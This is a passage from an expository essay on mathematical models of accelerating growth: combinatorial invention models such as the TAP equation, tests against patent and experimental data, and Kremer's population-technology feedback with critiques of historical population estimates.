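Inventions often have more than two parts. The biologist Stuart Kauffman used the term "adjacent possible" for the set of things that can be made next from what exists now. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, turned the idea into an equation that counts combinations of every size. Researchers call it the TAP equation, after the theory of the adjacent possible. With a term for losses, it reads:

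M(t+1) = (1 − μ)M(t) + Σ αᵢ C(M(t), i)

M(t) is the number of items at step t, and μ is the share of them that people lose or abandon in one step, as they abandoned carriages after the car arrived. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from M. The coefficient αᵢ is the share of those combinations that yield a new item in one step, and it usually falls as i rises because larger combinations are harder to make work. The sum runs up to i = M, the combination of all the items. Some versions start at i = 1, which represents modifying a single item, and others start with pairs.

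If every combination worked, growth would be implausibly fast. In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023) start with two items, assume that none are lost, and get 3, 7, 127 and about 10³⁸ items over the next four steps. Each new item at least doubles the number of possible combinations, because people can add it to any earlier combination or leave it out.

*Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) gives a milder example. In each unit of time, each single item has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a new one, each pair a 1 in 10,000 chance, each group of three a 1 in a million chance, and so on for larger groups. A stock of M items is then expected to produce 1.01^M − 1 new items per unit of time. The table applies the paper's formulas to stocks of different sizes.

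| Items | New items per unit of time | Growth rate | Average time left until the stock becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.0% | 242 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 1.7% | 47 |
| 200 | 6.3 | 3.2% | 15 |
| 500 | 144 | 29% | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 20,958 | 2,096% | 0.005 |

A society that starts with 10 items spends about four fifths of the time reaching its first 100. Combination contributes little during this slow phase. With 10 items, modifying single items supplies about 96 per cent of the growth, and combining pairs contributes more only above about 200 items. The long flat part of the curve is therefore close to ordinary exponential growth at about 1 per cent.

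Cortês and colleagues separate modification from combination more sharply. In one version of their model, modification adds 1 per cent per step, and any given combination has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a new item. The stock grows exponentially for about 210 steps, then explodes when it reaches about 17 items. The exponential phase shows essentially no sign of the coming explosion. If this model were right, a long record of steady growth would neither rule out a later explosion nor be evidence for one.

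### Why the equation reaches infinity

Steel and colleagues prove that, in a random, continuous-time version of the model, the stock of items becomes infinite in a finite time if none are lost. When there are n items, the average wait for the next one is 1/λₙ, where λₙ is the total rate at which all possible combinations produce new items. The average time to reach an infinite stock is the sum of these waits, beginning with the wait at the starting stock.

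If people only modify single items, λₙ is proportional to n. The sum of 1/n has no upper limit, so the stock keeps growing but never becomes infinite in a finite time. If pairs have any nonzero chance of working, λₙ eventually grows at least as fast as n². The sum of 1/n² is finite, so infinitely many inventions fit into a finite time. Larger combinations shorten the waits further, but the result holds without them. In the example above, the average time is 241.73, with a standard deviation of 12.26.

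Steel and colleagues show that if items can also be lost, the stock must either explode or fall to zero, and that the expected time until one of these happens is finite. The stock has no stable level to settle at, unlike a stock of skills with constant invention and proportional losses. When they added a 1 per cent loss rate to the example and ran it ten times, seven runs exploded and three died out. Runs that reached about 100 items exploded soon afterwards. Halving the loss rate would reduce the chance of extinction to at most about 0.1 per cent, according to a bound in the paper.

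Cortês and colleagues found that even losses just below the level that would prevent the explosion delay it only a little. In one of their examples, a stock of two items explodes after 85 steps without losses and never explodes if losses exceed 0.5 per cent per step. At 0.4 per cent it takes 167 steps, and at 0.4999 per cent it takes 686. A society would be extremely unlikely to stay near this threshold for long.

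The infinity comes from treating time as continuous. The original equation adds a finite number of items at each time step, so it never reaches infinity, although its numbers soon become meaningless. Cortês and colleagues suggest that the number of inventors might limit how many ideas people can generate and test, but they leave modeling this for future work.

### Applying the equation to economic history

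Koppl and colleagues proposed the equation as a model of how the world economy developed. According to Cortês and colleagues, Koppl's group later applied it to output per person, the growing variety of manufactured goods and the family tree of US patent applications. If the model is right, the same process produced both the long slow phase and the steep industrial rise, so the rise needs no special cause.

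Steel and colleagues make the case with rough counts of tools. Early toolmakers had perhaps a dozen kinds, people of the late Ice Age several hundred, and Mesopotamians 5,000 years ago perhaps thousands, while people today have billions of different goods. World output also rose very slowly for most of the past 2,000 years and then steeply from about 1850. Population growth explains part of this, but output per person follows a similar curve. The comparison is qualitative, since they did not fit their equation to either record. They also warn that output is a coarse measure of technical complexity, because an oil exporter can raise world output considerably with fairly simple technology.

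Proponents of the view that inventions arise by combining earlier ones acknowledge that the rate of invention may instead have been low and constant until mass production, international transport and computing raised it over one or two centuries. They reply that these causes were themselves combinations of earlier ideas. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any outside cause of growth can be redescribed as an earlier invention.

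In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) went further and fitted the equation to data, choosing a different version for each record.

| Record | What combines | Resulting equation | Fitted date of singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lists of milestones in natural and human history | Any number of earlier milestones | Rate grows exponentially with the number of milestones | 2058 and 2016 |
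| World population, 1000 to 2020 | Pairs of people | dN/dt proportional to N² | 2084 |
| World output, 700 to 2018 | Output and people | dK/dt proportional to K^1.5 | 2048 |
| US patents, 1800 to 2020 | Any number of technology codes | Patents grow exponentially with the number of codes | None |

Bellina and colleagues' population model counts pairs of people because reproduction takes two, so it doesn't describe invention. However, a population twice as large has about twice as many couples, not four times as many, so this doesn't explain why growth should rise with the square of population. The fitted equation also predicts that the population should now be growing by about 120 million people a year. Bellina and colleagues describe this as aligned with the actual average of 75 million between 2020 and 2023, but it is 60 per cent higher.

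For world output, they assume that growth is proportional to output multiplied by population, and that population is proportional to the square root of output, which gives the exponent of 1.5. The second assumption comes from historical data, so the exponent is based partly on observation and is not predicted by the theory of combinations alone. Their figure for world output in 2018, $3.4 quadrillion, is more than 20 times the usual estimates. If every year's figure were too high by the same factor, the date of the singularity would stay the same, but an uneven error would change it.

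Bellina and colleagues put little weight on the dates. One of the two milestone lists gives a singularity in 2016, which has already passed. The predicted date also depends heavily on where the data end. Someone using the population record available in Charlemagne's time would have expected a singularity about 300 years ahead, and someone using the record available in Napoleon's time would have expected one about 30 years ahead. Their step-by-step version of the milestone model gives further milestones in about 2045 and 2065, the second after the supposed singularity.

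### How many parts, and how long they stay useful

A technology may stop contributing to new ones long before people forget it. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, added this kind of ageing to a model in which each invention needs k earlier ones. In their first version, the weight of an old invention is proportional to n^(−γ), where n is the number of inventions made since. With γ = 0.5, for example, an invention with 100 successors counts a tenth as much as one with a single successor. Adding up the weights of the whole stock gives:

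dN/dt proportional to N^(k(1 − γ))

Let N be the number of inventions, k the number of parts combined in each new one, and γ, between 0 and 1, a measure of how fast inventions age. N diverges if the exponent in its growth equation is above 1, which happens when k > 1/(1 − γ). Divergence is therefore more likely when each invention combines more parts, and less likely when inventions age faster. If inventions combine in pairs, growth diverges when γ is below one half, is exponential when γ equals one half, and is slower than exponential above that. If they combine in threes, the threshold is two thirds.

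In a second kind of ageing, the weight of an invention falls exponentially, so very old inventions become practically useless and there is no singularity. In one example, an invention loses half its weight by the time about 350,000 others have followed it. Growth looks hyperbolic while all the inventions are still fairly recent. Later, old inventions lose their usefulness as fast as new ones arrive, so the useful pool stops growing and people add a constant number of inventions per year. Building each invention from more parts doesn't change this outcome.

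The choice between the two kinds of ageing therefore matters more than any number in the model. Both kinds occur in history. People still use the needle, which Steel and colleagues date to 60,000 years ago, but few engineers now build on the techniques of the harness maker. Solé and colleagues, who mainly aimed to find the conditions for a singularity rather than to fit data, did not establish which pattern is more common.

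### Testing and processing ideas

The most common objection to these models is that nearly all combinations are useless and someone has to find the useful ones. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compares invention to plant breeding, in which a research station crosses existing varieties to produce new ones. He argues that growth is ultimately limited more by our ability to process an abundance of new ideas into usable form than by our ability to generate them.

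If a society can test 1,000 combinations a year and 1 per cent of them work, it gains 10 inventions a year, whether it has 5,000 untested combinations or 5 million. Once people have more combinations than they can test, growth depends on testing capacity, and additional combinations don't speed it up. Growth is then super-exponential only if that capacity rises faster than the stock of inventions.

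In the TAP equation, αᵢ can't stay constant. People with a fixed amount of time test a smaller and smaller share of the possible combinations as their number grows. For αᵢ to stay constant, laboratories, workshops and customers would have to grow as fast as the number of combinations, which soon becomes impossible. In the 2022 slides for his work discussed below, Jones points out that a child's chemistry set allows more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. About 270 ingredients are enough.

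### The best of a very large number of draws

Most successful combinations also replace something instead of adding to it. A new recipe for steel, for example, matters if it makes better steel than the best existing recipe. Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) models this idea by treating each combination of ingredients as a random draw from a distribution of quality. Productivity in the model depends on the best draws so far.

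His result depends on how quickly high values become rare. Take an exponential distribution, where the probability that a draw exceeds z is e^(−z/b) and b is the average quality. This distribution has a "thin" tail, since very high values are extremely unlikely. Among N draws, the expected number above z is N × e^(−z/b). The best draw lies roughly where this number equals 1, because beyond that point people can expect to find less than one. Solving for z gives:

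best of N draws ≈ b ln N

Each doubling of N therefore improves the best draw by the same amount, as in Henrich's model of skill. If N doubles at regular intervals, the percentage growth rate of the best draw falls towards zero.

If each ingredient can be either included or left out, M ingredients allow N = 2^M recipes. When the quality of the best recipe grows with the logarithm of N, it grows in proportion to the number of ingredients, because ln(2^M) = M ln 2.

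| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Quality of the best recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 7b |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 14b |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | about 28b |
| 80 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 55b |

Doubling the number of ingredients squares the number of recipes but only doubles the quality of the best one. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does productivity, because the increasing rarity of improvements offsets the explosive growth in the number of recipes. If recipe quality instead follows a bell curve, very good recipes are even rarer, and the best one improves with the square root of the number of ingredients. Productivity then still grows exponentially, but at half the rate.

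A Pareto distribution has a fat tail, in which the probability of exceeding z falls only as a power of z, so exceptional finds are much more common. The best of N draws rises as a power of N. Samuel Kortum's earlier model of growth needed this kind of tail because its number of draws did not grow combinatorially. If inventors drew a combinatorial number of recipes from a Pareto distribution, productivity would rise exponentially with the number of ingredients. If the ingredients also multiplied over time, productivity would grow far faster than exponentially.

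Whether combination causes a singularity thus depends partly on what people measure. The TAP equation counts every working combination equally, while Jones's model tracks how good the best one is. A society could invent a million new kinds of chair without making one that is much more comfortable.

Even Jones's exponential result is too optimistic if people have to examine every recipe. A billion people, each testing one recipe per second, would need about 38 million years to test every combination of 80 ingredients. Any society that makes good use of its possible combinations must have some way to ignore most of them.

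### Evidence from patents and other records

Patents let researchers observe combination directly, because the US Patent Office assigns each invention codes for the technologies it involves. A patent with several codes therefore records a combination. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) analysed these codes for patents from 1790 to 2010 and found a constant split between patents that refine an existing combination of technologies and patents that introduce a new one. The creation of new codes, which stand for new technological building blocks, has slowed considerably.

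This supports the view that people invent mainly by combining things they already have. After more than two centuries, inventors have not run out of new combinations, even with fewer new building blocks. But the constant split between new combinations and refinements fits poorly with the TAP equation. In the example from Steel and colleagues, modifications of single items fall from about 96 per cent of new items when there are 10 items to about 0.05 per cent when there are 1,000. The comparison is loose, because refining a combination isn't quite the same as modifying a single item. Still, if the supply of possible combinations drove the pace of invention, new combinations should make up a growing share of patents.

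Researchers disagree about whether the number of patents is heading for a singularity. Solé and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to US patents from about 1980 on, and their best fit diverges in 2027. They also divided the whole record into three periods and estimated the growth exponent r for each. It is about 1 during the industrial revolution and about 0.5 from then until late in the 20th century. For the most recent period, the paper's text gives 2, but a figure caption gives 1.5. Bellina and colleagues used data up to 2020 and treated growth since 1900 as exponential, with no singularity.

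The dispute is partly about which years to include. Solé and colleagues acknowledge this choice is difficult, because economic conditions and Patent Office policies cause some of the rapid changes. The count also gives a trivial patent the same weight as an important one.

Bellina and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing patents with technology codes instead of with time. Patents rise exponentially with the number of codes, doubling for roughly every 16,600 new codes. Codes accumulated at a steady rate until 1980, so patents also grew exponentially over time. At the 2020 level of about 160,000 codes, the fitted equation implies roughly 820 new patents for each new code. This version has no singularity because it lacks a feedback that would make the codes themselves multiply.

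Records of other kinds of novelty show that an expanding set of possibilities need not lead to an explosion. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (Loreto, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) reviews a model in which each novelty makes others possible, like a walker who discovers new paths on reaching a place for the first time. The model reproduces Heaps' law, under which new items appear at a decreasing rate as a record grows. In a collection of texts from Project Gutenberg, the number of distinct words rises as the 0.45 power of the total number of words, so doubling the amount of text increases the number of distinct words by only about 37 per cent. For tags that users attached to web pages on the site del.icio.us, the power is 0.78, so doubling the number of tags increases the number of distinct tags by about 72 per cent. These rates are per word or per tag, not per year, so new items could still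 appear faster and faster over time if people wrote or tagged fast enough.

### Knowing which combinations to try

People use semantic knowledge, which is what they know about the properties and uses of things, to choose which objects to combine. Someone who knows that sharp stones cut and plant fibres bind will try tying a stone to a stick long before trying combinations with no likely use. In *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025) tested how much this knowledge helps.

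In one experiment, 1,243 participants did a computer task that starts with six basic items. Participants combine up to three items at a time, and a successful combination produces a new item that they can use in later ones. With 10 items there are 285 possible combinations, most of which fail. Some participants saw pictures of real objects, such as a stone or a log, while others saw abstract symbols that followed the same rules. Participants worked alone or in groups of six, whose members could look at each other's discoveries.

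Groups that saw real objects found roughly 70 per cent more distinct items than groups that saw symbols, judging by the regression coefficient of 0.55. Groups that saw symbols found about as many as computer programs that chose at random, even when their members had access to other people's discoveries. Among groups with real objects, those whose members looked at one another's discoveries more often gained more from their knowledge of the objects. Participants who recognised the objects also tended to combine dissimilar ones, as the maker of an axe combines a cutting edge with a handle.

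The researchers found a similar pattern in simulations of 100 learners, who learned from successful combinations and passed their knowledge to the next generation. Populations with both semantic knowledge and social learning accumulated about twice as many items as populations with social learning alone. The synergy here is between two ways of learning rather than two inventions. Copying supplied more examples to learn from, and better knowledge made the next attempts more likely to succeed.

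The experiment probably overstates how much familiar knowledge helps at the frontier of technology, because its designers chose recipes that make sense in the real world. Inventors who work with a newly discovered material may be more like the participants who saw symbols. Nevertheless, the result weakens the objection that a growing number of combinations must overwhelm the people who test them. If people also learn from each discovery which combinations to avoid, the share of attempts that succeed need not fall as the number of possibilities rises. Jones's and Weitzman's conclusions depend on whether this learning keeps up with the possibilities over the long run, which the study did not measure.

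### Technologies and the goals they serve

The usefulness of an invention also depends on people's goals. A better tyre, for example, is of little use before people want to drive. The models described so far treat the usefulness of a combination as fixed, whereas *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2025) simulates societies in which both technologies and goals change.

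They represent a society's technologies as one string of zeros and ones, and its needs, problems and goals as another. The more closely the strings match, the more effective the technology is. Effectiveness, E, runs from 0 to 1, and the length of a string stands for its complexity. The society's resources are:

R = (length of goals × E) − (length of technologies × (1 − E))

If both strings are 10 digits long and E is 0.8, the society gains 8 resources, spends 2 and has 6 left. If E is 0.4, it gains 4, spends 6 and so loses 2. Complex technology therefore drains resources if it doesn't serve the society's goals. Resources also determine how many changes the society can try in each generation. Each change deletes, alters or adds one digit in either the technologies or the goals. Two settings control how often the society accepts changes at random and how often it accepts only those that improve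 the match.

Winters and Charbonneau ran 1,000 simulations at each combination of settings, for up to 10,000 generations. About 98 per cent of runs ended because the society ran out of resources. When societies accepted nearly all changes at random, every run failed. When they accepted almost only improvements, they survived longest on average, about 3,060 generations, but most of these societies stayed very simple, with strings of about 11 digits. Their technologies already suited their goals, so few changes could improve the match.

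Sustained growth required strong selection for better matches in both strings and enough random change to disrupt a good existing match. Selection then favoured additions, since there are more ways to lengthen a string than to alter or shorten it. Longer strings could gain more resources, which allowed more attempts, and in some runs growth accelerated until it reached the simulation's upper limit. At the setting with the highest survival rate, 11.4 per cent of societies lasted all 10,000 generations.

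The 98 per cent is an average over all the settings the researchers chose, including hopeless ones, and the simulated societies can't trade or learn from neighbours. It therefore isn't an estimate of how often real societies fail. The model also assumes that each additional goal raises potential resources by the same amount. Its more useful result is that acceleration requires people to keep finding new uses for technology and to gain enough from them to support further attempts. The TAP equation leaves out both conditions, which may be why it so easily produces explosive growth.

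### What a steep curve can show

A model's ability to reproduce slow growth followed by a steep rise is fairly weak evidence for it, because several mechanisms lead to much the same curve. Von Foerster's equation for population is mathematically identical to the model of inventions that combine in pairs. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, report that a very simple model, different from the TAP equation, accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation in world economic and population growth between the years 1 and 1973.

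High percentages of this kind are also easier to achieve than they seem, because the largest values dominate the calculation. Suppose a quantity takes the values 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 and 1,280 in successive periods. A model that wrongly predicts zero for the first four periods but is right about the last four still explains 99.4 per cent of the variation. A good fit to two thousand years of output can therefore come mostly from fitting the last two hundred, and it is weak evidence that the theory explains the long slow phase, which it is also supposed to do.

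The freedom to choose among versions weakens the evidence further. Bellina and colleagues can describe hyperbolic growth with different exponents, as well as exponential growth, by changing which combinations count. This flexibility is useful for describing data, but it also means that fitting any one curve gives the theory little support. A good fit can show that growth did not proceed at a constant rate and that a single feedback could have produced the record without an outside push, but it can't identify the feedback or rule out an outside push.

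Better tests would use predictions about quantities other than the total, such as how many descendants each item has, meaning later items that incorporate it directly or indirectly. In one simulation by Steel and colleagues, most items had few descendants and a small number had very many, in a pattern close to a power law with an exponent of about 1.2. The exact value depends on how readily items combine and how many can go into one invention. Patent records show which inventions build on which, so researchers can also count descendants for real technologies, and a theory with the wrong mechanism would be much less likely to match the resulting pattern.

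## How population growth and technology drive each other

Models of combination mostly leave out the number of inventors. For most of history, inventions such as a better plough or a new crop fed more people, and a larger population had more inventors and more ideas, some of which raised food output again.

Suppose that the farmers of an isolated valley at first find one improvement per century, and that each improvement lets the valley feed 10 per cent more people. After the first improvement, people are no cleverer, but there are 10 per cent more potential inventors, so the next improvement takes about 91 years. After eight improvements, the population has more than doubled, and the next takes only about 47 years.

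The loop works because ideas are non-rival, which means any number of people can use one at the same time. Crop rotation, for example, takes no more effort to invent for a million families than for a thousand. The model of this loop assumes that each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, so doubling the population doubles the number of ideas. In Henrich's model of skill, by contrast, the benefit of a larger population rises only with the logarithm of its size.

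### From three assumptions to a hyperbola

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, wrote the loop as three equations. Output, Y, depends on the level of technology, A, and the population, p, which works a fixed amount of land:

Y = A p^α

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so doubling the population less than doubles output. Output per person is A p^(α−1), which falls as more people share the land.

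The next assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Population grows when income per person is above a certain level, ȳ, and shrinks when it is below. Kremer assumes that this adjustment is immediate, so income always equals ȳ. This "subsistence" income need not mean bare survival. It is whatever income makes births equal deaths, and it can differ between societies. Setting output per person equal to ȳ and solving for population gives:

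p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If α is two thirds, population rises with the cube of technology, so a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

Finally, each person contributes to technology at the same rate, g, and a new idea improves existing technology by a percentage:

dA/dt = g p A

Technology therefore grows at the percentage rate gp, and population grows at the rate gp/(1−α). Multiplying that rate by the population gives the number of people added per year:

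dp/dt = [g/(1−α)] p²

This is the growth equation with r = 2, so population growth is hyperbolic.

Countries copy technology from each other, so the model doesn't imply that populous countries should be richer or more inventive than small ones. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology invented by at least as many people. A sudden rise in births wouldn't necessarily speed up invention either, because extra people lower income in the short run, and poorer people may have less time or schooling to invent anything. With land's share of output at one third, however, total invention would fall only if each person's inventiveness rose faster than the cube of income. This problem doesn't arise in the model over the long run, because population grows only after technology has improved enough to support more people.

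Ester Boserup proposed instead that crowding forces people to adopt new techniques. Kremer objects that, if so, people would have put less effort into invention as they became richer, but income and the pace of invention rose together.

### Population growth since one million BC

Kremer compared the growth rate of world population with its size over 37 periods, from one million BC to 1990. Annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and population size explained 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. The table multiplies several of his population figures by that slope and compares the results with the growth he recorded over the following period.

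| Year | Population (millions) | Growth predicted by the slope (% per year) | Recorded growth (% per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.002 | 0.0045 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.003 | 0.034 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.026 | 0.139 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.089 | 0.056 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58 | 2.02 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33 | 1.81 |

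The predictions fit well between 1500 and 1960 but poorly for early farming societies, which grew about 13 times as fast as predicted after 5000 BC and five times as fast after 1000 BC. These errors barely affect the 92 per cent share explained, which mostly reflects modern growth. When Kremer gave more weight to longer periods, the share fell to 62 per cent. He also found some evidence that growth before 200 BC was higher than the later relationship implies, and suggested that the settlement of new land and biological evolution may be reasons.

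The slope depends partly on whose estimates he used. It is close to 0.5 with the population series of Edward Deevey and Colin Clark but 0.82 with John Durand's, which has only five periods. In every series, larger populations grew faster.

### How much anyone knows about ancient populations

Most of Kremer's figures for the years from 10,000 BC to 1900 come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy and Jones wrote that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) examines how they arrived at these figures. No country held a modern census before the late 18th century, and most held none until the 19th. McEvedy and Jones admit that there are almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and nothing to base calculations on for north-west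 Africa before the 19th century, yet they give figures for both.

The compilers filled gaps in the population data partly by analogy. In their estimates, Afghanistan has half the population of Iran in every year before 1900, and 35 per cent of countries have exactly the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. Elsewhere they estimated how many people a given kind of economy could support. That method is a particular problem for tests of the Malthusian assumption, because if the compilers inferred population from their idea of the technology, a correlation between the two partly reflects their own reasoning.

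McEvedy and Jones also preferred a world total for the year 1 that fitted an exponential curve. Kremer points out that this smoothing should bias the results against his model, since a constant growth rate would hide any acceleration. Random errors should do the same, because if an estimate is too low, growth from that date looks too fast, and a small population appears to go with high growth. Both arguments hold for the ancient period on its own. But if a compiler assigns slow, constant growth to the distant past and modern censuses show fast growth, a regression across both periods will find that larger populations grew faster, even if the early figures are guesses.

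Estimates of historical population differ so much that a curve based on them can establish little. For 4000 BC, McEvedy and Jones give 7 million people, while Deevey gives 86.5 million. Between the years 1 and 1000, population grows by 56 per cent in McEvedy and Jones's series and by 3 per cent in Durand's.

There is no reasonable doubt, however, that population growth sped up at some point. If the population had always grown at 1 per cent a year, the 900 million people alive in 1800 would have descended from a single person about 2,070 years earlier. The estimates are good enough to show that ancient growth was much slower than modern growth, but not that the growth rate rose in proportion to population.

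Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, examined whether better technology before the industrial era led to larger populations rather than lasting gains in income. They compared countries, which requires even more detailed figures than a world total. Guinnane explains that they also took their populations from McEvedy and Jones, and that where the atlas covers a whole region, they assigned every country in it the same population density. They derived the figures for three quarters of their countries in the western hemisphere this way. Their comparison is therefore not an independent check on Kremer's data.

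### Five regions separated by the sea

At the end of the last ice age, rising seas almost cut off contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer treats this as a natural experiment. If the regions began with similar technology and population densities, the largest region had the most people and should have progressed fastest. The table gives his figures for about 1500, when voyages across the Atlantic had just restored contact.

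| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Density in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | not calculated |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Next came Australia, whose people hunted and gathered, and then Tasmania, which lacked several mainland tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Flinders Island came last, and its population died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. If every order were equally likely, the chance of this one would be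 1 in 120, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island.

This comparison largely avoids the problem with the population estimates, because land area and the tools people used are much easier to establish than their numbers. The density estimates are less certain, and those for Tasmania and Australia overlap, so either could have been denser. Kremer attributes the overlap to Australia's deserts. The Old World was more clearly denser than the Americas, which would have needed about 186 million people to match it, more than 13 times Kremer's estimate of their population.

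However, the five regions can differ in many ways besides population. The Old World may have had better plants and animals to domesticate, and people had lived there far longer. Tasmania is a closer match for the mainland because its people had the same cultural origins, but its toolkit became simpler after the separation. Kremer's basic equation can't produce this decline because it has no term for lost technology. The bottom of the ranking therefore fits Henrich's account of failed copying better than Kremer's account of invention, although both connect technology with population.

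The equation also predicts the actual densities poorly. To reach the Old World's density by 1500, Kremer needs growth to rise about six times as steeply with population as it does in his world population data. Even then, the predicted density of the Americas is less than a sixth of his estimate. At that steepness, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4 per cent a year in 1500, more than five times the recorded world rate, and would have become infinite by about 1573. Kremer acknowledges that the calculation requires "heroic assumptions", including equally good land everywhere and instant diffusion of technology within each region. The comparison thus supports a link between population and technological progress but gives little support to this equation.

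### Other models of the same loop

The hyperbola is older than Kremer's explanation of it. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this curve:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The typical error was about 7 per cent, and the date of the singularity was uncertain by 5.5 years either way. Their explanation was that people who communicate can form coalitions and act together against nature, so a larger population may improve everyone's chances. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so each does worse as their number rises. The three, who worked in electrical engineering, did not include technology as a separate quantity.

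In 1979, Rein Taagepera modelled how population and technology drive each other, and included nonrenewable resources. As Sandberg describes the model, technology raises the population's growth rate towards a maximum, and a larger population speeds up technology until the effect levels off. Growth is hyperbolic at first. If resources run out early, population levels off and then probably declines. If societies learn to recycle in time, hyperbolic growth lasts longer. If the population becomes large while resources remain, growth becomes doubly exponential, which is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. Shifts between these phases can be abrupt.

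Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, fitted the years from 400 to 1900 separately. His curve is steeper than von Foerster's, with r at about 2.4, and reaches infinity in 1980. If technology grew only in proportion to the number of innovators, r would be 2. Taagepera suggests that a higher value could mean that interaction among innovators matters too, which would be a form of synergy between people. The curve fits poorly before 400; for 10,000 BC it gives 47 million people, 13 times the average estimate.

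Andrey Korotayev's version, as Sandberg presents it, replaces Kremer's instant adjustment with a gradual one:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

N is population, T is technology and bT is the number of people that technology can support. Population grows towards this limit, which rises as technology improves. If population stays close to the limit, N is roughly bT, and the second equation becomes dT/dt = cbT², which again gives hyperbolic growth.

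Francis Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007) concentrates on how innovations spread. Competition for scarce resources favours more efficient methods, so goods and information move with less waste. People also coordinate by using what others leave in a shared medium, as when walkers follow a worn path or readers use a published table. A better medium spreads solutions to more people, some of whom use them to improve the medium. In Kremer's terms, this could raise g, the rate at which each person contributes to technology, without population growth. Heylighen argues mainly in qualitative terms and gives no measured value for this effect.

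### Why population left the curve

The date of the break depends on the curve. This table compares Taagepera's averages of published population estimates with both formulas.

| Year | Estimated population (billions) | Von Foerster's curve | Taagepera's curve for 400 to 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.31 | 2.15 | 2.59 |
| 1960 | 3.04 | 2.79 | 4.21 |
| 1980 | 4.44 | 3.97 | infinite |
| 1990 | 5.28 | 5.03 | – |
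| 2000 | 6.02 | 6.88 | – |
| 2010 | 6.86 | 10.9 | – |

By 1940, population was already 11 per cent below the level projected from growth before 1900. Yet Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994 it was still ahead of von Foerster's prediction. According to Kremer's figures, the growth rate peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and fell to 1.8 per cent in the 1980s, although the population had grown by nearly half.

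Kremer attributes the slowdown to rising income. At low incomes, richer populations grow faster because fewer people die. At higher incomes, parents have fewer children. They give up more income for each hour of childcare when wages are high, especially women whose earnings have risen, and they may also spend more on each child's education. The resulting fall in birth rates is called the demographic transition.

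In Kremer's full model, the feedback between population and technology eventually lifts income above subsistence. With α at two thirds, if technology improves by 1 per cent a year, population must grow by 3 per cent a year to keep income at subsistence. World population has never grown much faster than 2 per cent a year. Once technology improves too fast for population growth to keep up, income rises, and eventually families become rich enough to want fewer children. Charles Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) describes the corresponding pattern in living standards, which changed little for thousands of years and then rose dramatically in less than two centuries.

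Taagepera instead models growth as slowing because population is nearing the number of people the Earth can support, and projects a ceiling of about 10.2 billion. *Two Phases in World Population Growth* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) applies this idea to the past 5,000 years, which it divides into two periods of faster-than-exponential growth that each ended at such a limit. However, a shortage of food or land should lower incomes and raise death rates. Growth slowed in recent decades while people were becoming richer, which fits Kremer's explanation better. A limit may still explain the earlier halt around the years 1 to 400, for which no comparable income data exist.

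According to Sandberg, Heylighen interprets the slowdown in population growth in the 1970s as a shift to smaller families that invest more in each child. Better-educated children could contribute more to technology, so progress might continue even as population growth slows. Whether better education makes up for slower population growth depends on how hard new ideas are to find.

### When ideas get harder to find

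In Kremer's simplest model, a fixed number of people would improve technology by the same percentage every year. Charles Jones thought this unlikely, because world population kept growing after the Second World War but productivity growth did not speed up. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the equation that Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

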